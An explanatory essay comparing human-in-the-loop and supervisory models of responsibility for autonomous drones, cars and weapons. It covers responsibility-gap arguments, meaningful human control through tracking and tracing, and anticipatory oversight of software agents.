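# Human-in-the-loop and supervisory models of responsibility for autonomous systems

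## The two models and the terms they use

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out some of its actions without a person steering it. Common examples are self-driving cars, delivery drones and certain weapons. Two competing models describe how people stay responsible for what these machines do. In the human-in-the-loop model, a person must decide or approve each consequential action. In the supervisory model, responsibility lies with whoever sets up and runs the machine's supervision, and depends on whether that supervision was adequate.

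An invented accident shows how the two models differ. A company flies twenty delivery drones over a town, and one employee monitors them all. On a gusty afternoon, a drone descending towards a front garden drifts over the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's collarbone. The software had measured the wind as just inside the permitted range. The employee had an abort button, but she was dealing with a low battery on another drone and did not see the drift.

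An investigator who holds the human-in-the-loop model looks for the person who decided on the descent that broke the collarbone, and finds nobody. Either the company was wrong to let a drone land near people without anyone deciding that it should, or the case is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame, though it seems that someone should. An investigator who holds the supervisory model cares much less about who approved the landing. She asks who set the wind limit and on what tests, why one person was overseeing twenty drones, whether the drift should have set off an alarm, and how long an abort takes. The company has to answer these questions even if its answers turn out to be good. If they are bad, the people who made those choices are responsible, including some who were not at work that afternoon.

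### Approving, watching and setting limits

People can control the landing in three ways. The employee can approve it, so that the drone hovers until she presses a key. She can watch with a veto, so that the drone lands unless she stops it. A person in this role is usually called a human on the loop. Or someone can set limits in advance, such as a maximum gust speed or a minimum distance from people, so that nobody needs to watch this particular landing. The human-in-the-loop model requires approval, while the supervisory model allows any mixture of the three that is adequate to the risk.

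Approval and veto are adjacent levels on the best-known scale of automation. The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of people operating underwater vehicles remotely, and is reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024). At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) object that such a scale treats a difference in kind as a difference in degree. The difference matters when the person cannot respond. If an employee supervising drone landings faints, drones that need her approval stay in the air, while drones subject only to her veto continue to land.

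The supervisory model takes its name from supervisory control, an engineering idea that Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop. A person gives a computer instructions from time to time and gets information back, while the computer runs the continuous cycle of sensing and acting by itself. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which Tsamados and colleagues list in order of time:

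1. Plan the task and how to do it.
2. Teach the computer the plan, in other words program it.
3. Monitor the automatic action for failures.
4. Intervene, by taking over once the machine has reached its goal or by interrupting it in an emergency.
5. Learn from experience.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sorts Sheridan's five functions by when they happen. Planning and teaching come before the machine acts, monitoring and intervening come during the action, and learning comes afterwards. The human-in-the-loop model relies almost entirely on monitoring and intervening. Approval is not a separate function on Sheridan's list, but an approver has to monitor each proposed act and intervene when she refuses one. The supervisory model depends on all five functions, so choosing a bad wind limit or leaving an incident log unread counts against a person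 just as missing an alarm does.

Baum and colleagues also argue that the more of a process a machine handles, the less a person can monitor it without destroying the independence that made the machine worth using. They conclude that supervision shifts mainly to the time before and after the process runs. They have in mind software that triages dozens of messages an hour. Their argument is strongest for acts that are numerous and individually minor, and applies much less to a missile launch.

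The list of five functions is not fixed, either. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six, with discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate item between monitoring and intervening. The drone accident happened at that point, since the employee was monitoring and had the means to intervene but did not discover the drift.

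### What the loop words leave out

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position, which indicates little about what she can change, so Baum and Laux define both phrases by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process by default produces its result without her, but she could prevent, modify or override it.

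Baum and Laux then divide the corrective role by time. A person may correct the machine while it acts, read the logs at the end of the week and change the settings, or set limits beforehand and revise them as results come in. Only correction during the action can affect, for example, a landing already under way. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" to all of these cases. In its classic sense, the term refers to a person who watches the machine and can intervene at once, and this sense is more useful for assigning responsibility.

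One person can hold several of these roles in the same machine. In their example of a car, the driver must confirm each lane change, can override the car's choice of route, and cannot correct emergency braking as it happens, though she might set its sensitivity in advance. The question "Was there a human in the loop?" can therefore be answered only for a particular kind of act, not for a whole car or drone.

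Being in the right causal position does not ensure that a person oversees well. Someone who must click "approve" and does so without looking is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term human oversight for a person who is systematically prepared, and properly placed, to monitor and intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. They concede that there is no settled measure of "substantially". The difference between being in the loop and overseeing matters legally. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so on its wording even perfunctory human involvement is enough to take a decision outside it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which a well-equipped monitor may provide better than an inattentive approver.

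In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor, which they think confuses an information loop with a control loop. Someone in an information loop receives news and is not normally expected to act on it, while in an engineer's control loop, signals travel back to the machine and change what it does. The drone company could put an employee in front of twenty video feeds and truthfully call her a human in the loop, but only in the informational sense. They call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They would ask instead who is involved, where those people sit, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any real effect.

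Part of this critique does not apply to machines that move. Wilson and colleagues aim chiefly at software that makes or recommends decisions, where the outcome does not feed back to the sources of the data, and they grant that a person supervising a robot can be in a real control loop. Cars, drones and armed vehicles are robots in that sense. But it is as easy to confuse being informed with being in control with a drone as with a credit score, and their questions suit the accident well. The employee could see all twenty drones and could in principle stop any of them, but her button would have protected the pedestrian only if she had noticed the drift early enough to press it.

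### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is no clearer a word than "loop". At least four things go under it, and the drone accident can separate them.

An assigned task is a job that someone has to do. The employee's task is to watch the fleet, and an engineer's task was to choose the wind limit. Moral blame is criticism that a person deserves, and it ordinarily requires that she knew or should have known what was happening and could have acted otherwise. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened. Legal liability means that the law can require a person or company to pay compensation or face punishment. In some fields, a company is liable whether or not anyone was careless.

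A person or company can have one of these four kinds of responsibility without the others. The employee had the task of watching, but if no one could have followed twenty drones in that wind, she does not deserve blame for missing one. A court might make the company pay even if every manager acted sensibly. Answerability is the hardest to tell apart from the others, because people often treat a demand for an explanation as an accusation. Baum and colleagues argue that it can apply strictly, regardless of fault, because the person who set the machine to work had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On that view, the company's managers owe the pedestrian an explanation of the wind limit even if the limit was good.

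Supporters of the two models disagree partly because "responsibility" has several senses. Those who defend a human decision at each step are mostly concerned with blame, which requires a person who made the decision. The supervisory model is best suited to tasks and answerability, which organisations can assign in advance and in writing. Neither model determines legal liability, since a legislature can assign that as it chooses.

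### The supervisory architecture and two kinds of command

If people are to answer for the adequacy of an arrangement, it helps to know what the arrangement contains. A supervisory architecture is everything that governs how a machine is allowed to act, and for the drone fleet its parts come to this:

| Part | What someone has to settle |
| --- | --- |
| Operating limits | The places, times, weather and tasks for which a drone may fly on its own |
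| Testing and approval | Which trials the landing software must pass, and who accepts the results |
| Staffing | How many drones one person watches, for how long, and with what training |
| Alarms | Which events the screen flags, and how early |
| Means of stopping | Whether a drone can hold, turn back or land at once, and how long each takes |
| Records | What the company stores about the flight, the screen and the employee's actions |
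| Review | Who studies near misses, and who can tighten the limits afterwards |

Almost every entry is a decision that somebody made weeks or months before the accident. That calls for a distinction between two kinds of command. Personal command is a named individual's authority over a particular act, such as a driver's over a turn, a pilot's over a landing or an officer's over a strike. Infrastructural command, a label used here because there is no settled term, is authority over the conditions of many acts at once. People exercise it by designing, limiting and staffing the system in which those acts take place.

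In *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military AI from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe a shift from the human-in-the-loop model to the supervisory model. When systems only assist, a person has immediate authority. As autonomy increases, authority moves into system design and policy, and people no longer deliberate at the moment of action. Annett and Giordano consider this dangerous because responsibility can spread so thinly across designers, testers and commanders that none of them feels it.

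SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, describes the same movement in cars using levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, of which three matter most here. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being told. At level 3, the car does all the driving within its operating limits, and the person may stop watching but must take over when the car requests it. At level 4, the car drives within its operating limits and brings itself to a safe state if something goes wrong, so nobody needs to stand ready. A level 2 driver is on the loop and still has personal command. A level 4 passenger is not on the loop and has no personal command, so any command that remains is almost entirely infrastructural.

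A supervisory architecture may require human approval for certain acts, so one system can combine both models. The drone company, for example, could let its drones cruise unattended but require a keypress for any descent within ten metres of a person. Baum and colleagues call such conditions escalation triggers. Typical triggers would be uncertainty above a threshold or a situation new to the system. Annett and Giordano likewise propose mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, along with logs that an auditor can read. The person at a checkpoint exercises personal command, while the people who decided where to put it exercise infrastructural command.

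Authority can also pass the other way, from person to machine. Inagaki, in *Supervisory Control and Decision Making*, takes the case of the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali in 1995. A warning told the pilots that they were close to the ground, and they climbed at once, but they left out the speed brakes that they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract the brakes could have saved the aircraft, and he generalises the point. Let *f*(*x*) be the performance of the whole system under an allocation of authority *x*, let *D* be the set of all allowable allocations, and let *E* be the part of *D* in which a person always has the last word. Then

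max *f*(*x*) over *D* ≥ max *f*(*x*) over *E*,

since adding options can never lower the best available result. The inequality is trivially true, and it carries less than it seems to. It assumes that someone can find the better allocation in practice, and that performance is the only thing worth maximising. Anyone who thinks it matters in itself that a person decides will accept the inequality and reject the choice of *f*.

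### From undersea vehicles to software agents

Supervisory control predates the landmark 1978 report on undersea vehicles. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces it to work that he and William Ferrell published in 1967 on the time delay in operating a distant machine. An operator who sees everything late does better to send goals than to steer. In *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues found the same kind of job in nuclear plants, aircraft, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients. Bainbridge (1983) warned that automation may expand the problems of the human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

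For three decades this literature was mostly about performance and safety, until the debate over autonomous weapons added questions of responsibility. Tsamados and colleagues date the sustained argument over human control in defence from 2012, when the United States issued its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. A central term in that argument became "meaningful human control", which means control sufficient to keep people morally responsible for what an autonomous system does. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then made human oversight a general legal requirement for high-risk systems. By 2026 the older terms had become harder to apply because software agents were carrying out long chains of small actions, and Baum and Laux were redefining the loop in the same year that Wilson and colleagues proposed doing without it.

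## Arguments for a human decision at each step

The best-known reason for putting a person in the loop is a worry about blame, and the first examples were civilian. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had been adjusting its own settings since installation. Matthias asks who is responsible and finds nobody. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

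1. A person can fairly be blamed for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. Some acts of a learning machine are such that no person has both that control and that knowledge.
3. The machine itself is not a fit object of blame.
4. So for some harms that learning machines cause, nobody can fairly be blamed.

Matthias takes the first premise from ordinary practice. A buyer who runs a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after delivery has no complete manual. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works, and the designer has to permit them. The designer may know the overall error rate, but Matthias thinks that a statistic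 about lifts in general, for example, does not settle who is responsible for a particular lift's error.

### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. In his example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

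Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. They are at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it out anyway took on the risk. His more fundamental argument is that a machine able to learn can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

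Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow agrees that the comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the appeal of an autonomous weapon is that it chooses targets. If the machine really makes that choice, a court that convicts the officer punishes her for a decision she did not control.

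The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that punishment must make its object suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No existing or planned weapon came close to meeting this condition at the time. One that did would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as serious as sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument, but most of the debate has been about the responsibility of the humans.

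Sparrow then adds a premise, which Matthias does not use, that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. War always produces some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but Sparrow concludes that using a weapon that typically produces them would be unethical.

The two versions of the argument apply to different machines. Sparrow grants that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind, and his conclusion concerns future machines that act on their own reasons. Matthias's version requires only that the machine learns. A car whose software is fixed before release falls somewhere in between. It has stopped learning, but its makers still cannot tell from examining its neural network how it will respond to a scene they never tested.

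### What an approver is meant to add

Having a person approve each act is supposed to make the second premise false. The machine's proposals may be as unpredictable as before, but nothing happens until she has looked at one and agreed to it. She has knowledge of the act and control over it because she has seen the proposal and can refuse it. Supporters of the human-in-the-loop model can therefore accept the rest of the argument and treat it as a reason to require approval.

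Matthias mentions this remedy in a footnote and calls it trivial. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This overlooks that checking usually takes less work than searching. A machine could go through a thousand slides and pass on the forty that look cancerous. The system he describes would suit that arrangement, since its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, and a pathologist who reviewed the positives would be looking for the false alarms. His objection is much stronger where no expert is available, or where the machine works too fast or uses too much information for an expert to check it. His examples are a controller for sixteen lifts and the computer that runs a nuclear power plant.

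Sparrow thinks human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts it will last. He argues that battles are getting faster, that an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and that once one country drops approval, others will have a strong incentive to follow. These are military forecasts, on which Sparrow, as a philosopher, has no special authority.

The first four steps apply in full to cars and civil drones, since none of them is specific to war. One of Matthias's cases is a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Sparrow's extra premise transfers less easily. People already accept that some road accidents are nobody's fault, and Matthias notes that societies spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. A gap in blame after a car crash is a good reason to arrange compensation and an explanation, but a weaker reason to require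 someone to approve every manoeuvre.

Requiring approval also works only if the system can wait safely. A drone can hover while a person decides, but a car at 100 km/h covers about 83 metres in three seconds, so waiting for approval to brake is dangerous.

### Decisions to kill

Some who defend requiring a human decision would still require it even if the blame problem disappeared. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) proposes a treaty built on the principle that each use of lethal force requires an informed and considered human decision. He treats whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably well as an empirical question, separate from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks it should not, however good the machine is.

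Asaro's grounds are partly legal. The laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Neither the harm nor the gain has a fixed value, and Asaro argues that a person partly sets these values by making the judgement. He also argues that a commander can pass authority to kill only to another responsible human, whose conduct she then has a duty to oversee. He compares a decision to kill with a trial, where a defendant is entitled to have people weigh the case, even if software would reach the same verdict more reliably.

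In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, asked whether it might be wrong to let lethal robots decide whom to kill even if they could obey the law and would save lives on average. He reported the belief that a human being has to make the decision and so take responsibility for each life lost. When he presented the report, he said that taking any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Writers on the subject usually call this the argument from dignity.

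The obvious objection is that if the machine would kill fewer civilians, anyone who insists on a human decision has to justify the extra deaths. Asaro answers that a machine with better judgement should advise the soldier, who then benefits from its accuracy and still makes the decision. That is a good answer when there is time to take advice and when people who receive it do about as well as the machine would have done alone.

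A different objection is that older weapons also offend against dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. A gunner shelling a hillside may not know who is there. Defenders of the argument can reply that somebody at least considered the lives at risk when choosing the hillside. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a particular area for one hour may have considered them as well. Much depends on whether "each use of force" means a shot, a salvo or an operation, and dignity by itself does not seem to settle that.

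The argument barely applies to cars and parcel drones, because nobody is deciding that a person should die. Heyns made the same distinction, writing that surgical and rescue robots affect life and death but do not make the decision to kill. The nearest case on the road is a car that cannot avoid a collision and has to "choose" between two. Engineers can think about that choice for months beforehand, while a driver would have no time to deliberate. The argument does apply to armed police drones, and Asaro explicitly extends his principle to policing and border control.

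### Refusing an unlawful order

A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners can refuse, and military law in many countries requires her to refuse if the order is plainly criminal. A machine given the same order will carry it out unless somebody has programmed it not to. Requiring a human decision gives someone the chance to prevent the crime, so the argument holds even if every killing can be traced to a guilty commander. Greater accuracy does not answer it either, since a more accurate weapon is also more useful to a criminal.

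Heyns discusses this point only briefly. He doubts that robots could tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, and he repeats the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. The context for that remark is governments using such weapons domestically against demonstrators and political enemies.

It is hard to say how much protection soldiers' refusal of criminal orders provides. According to the same United Nations report, robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, would not torture unless programmed to, and do not rape. Replacing soldiers with robots removes both those who would have refused a criminal order and those who would have committed crimes that nobody ordered. We cannot determine from principle which group matters more.

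The protection that refusal offers also depends on how many people must agree to act. A ruler who needs a thousand soldiers to clear a square has to worry that many of them will not fire. If he needs only one approver for a thousand machines, he can keep replacing that person until he finds someone willing. A human would still decide each act, but most of the protection would be gone. The approver also has to recognise the crime, and a dot labelled "hostile" on a screen does not show that the man it represents has surrendered.

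In civilian work, too, a lorry driver can refuse to take out a vehicle with worn brakes, and a drone pilot can decline to fly over a crowd. Because these refusals mostly come before the journey, they are a reason to give someone the power to ground a fleet and to protect her job when she uses it, but not to have her confirm each lane change.

### An approver with five seconds

In a hypothetical case, a man at a screen has five seconds to approve a strike on a vehicle that a targeting system has marked with a red icon. He has no video or other source of information, but he knows that about nine in ten icons are correct. He approves the strike, and the vehicle turns out to have been carrying a family.

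The operator was in the loop and had control, at least in the sense that he could have refused. But he lacked knowledge of this vehicle and had no way of getting it. Suppose one icon in ten is wrong, and he is cautious and refuses twenty in every hundred. Because a wrong icon looks exactly like a right one, on average he refuses eighteen correct icons and two wrong ones. Eight of the eighty strikes he approves are still mistakes, so his caution reduces the number of strikes but not the proportion that are mistaken.

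So the second premise is true again, and the gap argument applies to the approver as it did to the commander. Sparrow anticipated this problem in 2007, when he described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the icons were wrong. Asaro says that a rushed and badly informed approver may be "no better than an automaton". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree that being in the loop is not enough for control. They instead propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the whole system.

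A defender of human approval can answer that the man should have refused. He knew that one strike in ten was a mistake, and someone who kills at those odds is reckless even if he cannot tell which strike is the mistaken one. This answer has some merit, since we blame drunk drivers without requiring them to know whom they will hit. But the people who bought the system and set the five-second limit knew the same figure and had months to think about it. If knowing the odds is enough for blame, they were to blame before the man sat down, and his keypress was not needed to make someone responsible.

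A more promising answer is to improve the conditions he works under. With live video he might notice children in the back seat that the software had missed, and with a radio he could ask a patrol. Asaro's conditions support this, since he requires that the decision-maker have time to deliberate, proper training and good information, and be accountable for the result. Even then the man may simply trust the icon, a tendency known as automation bias that experimenters have measured. His superiors also have to provide nearly everything on Asaro's list before the shift begins. Asaro accepts this consequence and calls it irresponsible to design a system that pushes people into such decisions. The most demanding version of the human-in-the-loop model therefore already includes much of the supervisory model.

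### Those who deny the gap

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by dividing responsibility within the chain of command.

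Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that where one way of holding people responsible does not fit a case, another may. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), goes further, arguing that there is "no gap, but abundance", meaning that many people are responsible for the same harm. In an earlier article, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he assumed for the sake of argument that the gap exists and asked whether someone could fill it simply by declaring that she takes responsibility, much as a person gives consent. He thought she could make herself answerable this way.

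The best reply is that someone can be answerable for a wrong without deserving blame that matches it. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, if the tests were thorough, the order was lawful and the risk was reasonable, the commander owes the families an explanation and the state may owe them money. But nobody deserves blame for anything like murder, which is what it would have been if a pilot had done the same thing. If the risk was unreasonable, the commander deserves blame for recklessness, which is serious but less so than deliberate killing.

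This reply seems right if the machine's act is the kind of wrong that a murderer commits. If the bombing was instead a malfunction with terrible results, it resembles a brake failure after a proper inspection, and there was no murder for anyone to answer for. Sparrow gets the stronger result by stipulating a machine that kills for its own reasons. For the drone that drifted over the pavement in a gust, the deniers have the better argument, because any blame anyone deserves is for the wind limit, the staffing or the alarm.

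Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think that the two sides often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions about responsibility unstated. They may assume either that blame tracks a responsibility people already have or that our practices of blaming make people responsible. On the first view, a responsibility gap could be something we discover, while on the second, a society might close one by changing its practices, as it does when it makes employers answer for their staff.

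### What has to come from evidence

Philosophical argument can establish what an approver needs to be responsible for an act: the power to refuse, time to use it, and some way of knowing that the machine is wrong. It can also show that a keypress without these things does not close the responsibility gap. It cannot establish how many errors people catch at a real screen, how much extra time would help, how often soldiers refuse criminal orders, or whether a military would keep requiring approval when fighting an enemy that did not. Even if all of Asaro's principles are right, a treaty based on them could still result in tired operators approving targets they have not properly assessed.

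## Arguments for judging the whole system of supervision

An operator who has five seconds and only a red icon to go on can refuse a strike, but he has no way to tell when he should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think he lacks the right kind of control, and that having him approve more strikes would not provide it. They look at everything that leads to the strike, including the software, the screen, the operator's training and the people who chose all three.

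"Meaningful human control" was already a popular term when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu take it to mean that humans have the final say over a weapon's lethal choices, which is close to the human-in-the-loop model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require less of humans at the moment of action but more beforehand.

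### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for what she does if the process behind her decisions responds to strong reasons in a fair range of situations, and if that process is her own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops him from helping a person in the street does not meet the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine and the people around it as one decision process, and adapt both conditions to it.

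They call their first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. "Respond" has an exact sense, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *P* be a fact, such as that children are present at a target, and let *M* be the method a commander uses to find out. *M* tracks *P* if:

- *M* would report *P* if *P* were true, and
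- *M* would not report *P* if *P* were false.

A system can have a good record without tracking the right thing. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but did it by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The delivery drone could have a similar fault. If its software averages the wind over a minute, the reading tracks the steady wind, while the danger to the pedestrian comes from gusts.

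The system has to track reasons in the same way. If a commander has good reason to call off an attack, the weapon's behaviour must change accordingly. These reasons must be human, but they can belong to designers, lawmakers or anyone else whose reasons are relevant, not just the operator.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be able to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The condition follows the reasoning applied to a drunk driver, who was in no state to drive safely when he crashed but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

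With a complex machine, someone other than the operator may have made the earlier choice. A pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance should check before flying that the cockpit will let him do his duty. He cannot inspect every part, so he depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and they may be responsible for a failure. The designers also have a duty to give him a system that he can check.

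The same person has to meet both tests. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume commanders will judge when to use it. The commanders know they will answer for its use, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. No one satisfies tracing, even though no one intends any misuse, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a responsibility gap.

### Control without approval

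Neither condition requires a person to approve the system's actions. Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts or reasons were different, so a system could meet this condition while nobody was watching. Tracing requires a person who understands the system, but she may have finished her work months earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject Asaro's demand that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They partly agree with Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedure, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself.

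Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A general who follows the procedure but can't judge these things does not satisfy tracing. Although their theory permits autonomous weapons in principle, they also think the robots of 2018 would fail tracking if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured settings.

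People can also gain control by changing a machine's surroundings. A car that cannot drive safely around cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. Operating limits work the same way, by keeping a machine out of situations it handles badly.

Judging the whole system of supervision still leaves room for human approval where it helps. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for "if-then" rules on weapons. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets out what people must do, such as confining the weapon to a fixed operating box, supervising it constantly, or deciding every critical event themselves. Whoever writes the rule has to justify the choice.

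Meaningful human control is not enough to make a system's behaviour good. Suppose a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what she wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say she has meaningful control and is guilty. They are right, so adequate supervision also needs standards for what the system is used to do.

### Proximal and distal reasons

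Tracking leaves open which reasons a system should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, take up this question for dual-mode cars, which either a person or software can drive. They begin with John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. On a simple reading of that model, someone who only chooses the destination is still in control of the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak, because her plan may be carried out by processes she neither understands nor controls.

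Their alternative is a scale of reasons, ordered by how closely each bears on the car's behaviour. When the car steers right, for example, the driver may want to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these reasons helps explain the turn. Reasons close to the action are proximal, and more remote and general ones are distal. According to Calvert, distal reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons concern how it carries the strategy out.

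A car can respond correctly to every proximal reason and still fail to respond to the distal one. It might slow, merge and give way correctly throughout a journey, yet drive as if the aim were to get home quickly when the driver planned to get home safely. A person approving each manoeuvre might find none to refuse. This is a strong argument for judging the whole system, because the fault appears only over the whole journey.

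Distal reasons can belong to people outside the car. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, treats operating limits and legislation as distal influences on a vehicle. Human reasons then influence the vehicle through its settings, such as a low maximum speed and a longer gap to the car in front.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that much of this work confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella, but no normative one. Similarly, a driver who is late may want to speed through a village, but a car that did what she wanted would not be under the right kind of control. Veluwenkamp argues that the underlying theory of responsibility needs normative reasons.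 Addicts, for example, respond to their desires but lack control because they cannot respond to their reasons to stop.

He then asks whose reasons the system tracks. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a drone avoids a pedestrian, it responds to a reason that the operator, the designer and the pedestrian all share. Tracking therefore cannot show which of them is responsible if the drone hits someone. Veluwenkamp considers three ways out:

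- Deny that all moral reasons are shared in this way.
- Return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, and find a new justification for the theory.
- Stop using tracking to assign responsibility, and leave that to tracing.

Veluwenkamp prefers the last option. Baum and colleagues choose a version of the first because they tie reasons to roles. A professor, for example, has reasons concerning her own students that other people do not have. For cars, drones and weapons, Veluwenkamp's choice seems simpler, since tracking then tests whether the system behaves as it should and tracing identifies who answers for it. For example, everyone has a reason to keep drones away from pedestrians, but the fleet manager answers for the wind limit because setting it was her job.

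### Rules beforehand and inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues turn distal reasons into a working procedure, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their example is a software agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week, it declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader has a duty to supervise them and would reject this pattern, though she might well have approved each refusal on its own. She has to tell the agent about that duty in advance and then review the whole week afterwards.

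They call what she writes in advance a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which a drone company could fill in like this:

- Purposes: deliver parcels within the hour.
- Limits of authority: never fly over a school playground.
- Considerations for cases the rules do not settle: a bystander's safety matters more than punctuality.
- Escalation triggers: hand the landing to a person if gusts pass a set speed.

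After each period of operation, someone checks what the machine did against the agenda and revises the agenda. The technology must let people express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, since a closed list of rules will miss cases. It must also keep records in a form and quantity that a person can read, and let revisions take effect quickly and reliably.

Baum and colleagues argue that this procedure already settles who is responsible. Their argument runs:

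1. A role brings duties to guard against certain harms, as a surgeon must guard against harm during an operation.
2. For someone who delegates work to an autonomous agent, setting, inspecting and revising the agenda is how she carries out that duty.
3. What she must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against.
4. So when harm occurs, the question is whether her agenda and her inspections were adequate to her role, whether or not she foresaw the particular act.

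Baum and colleagues include the decision to deploy in the duty, so people must wait to deploy a system until they can properly oversee it. Otherwise, the second premise could excuse people for using a machine that nobody should use, as long as they had written good rules.

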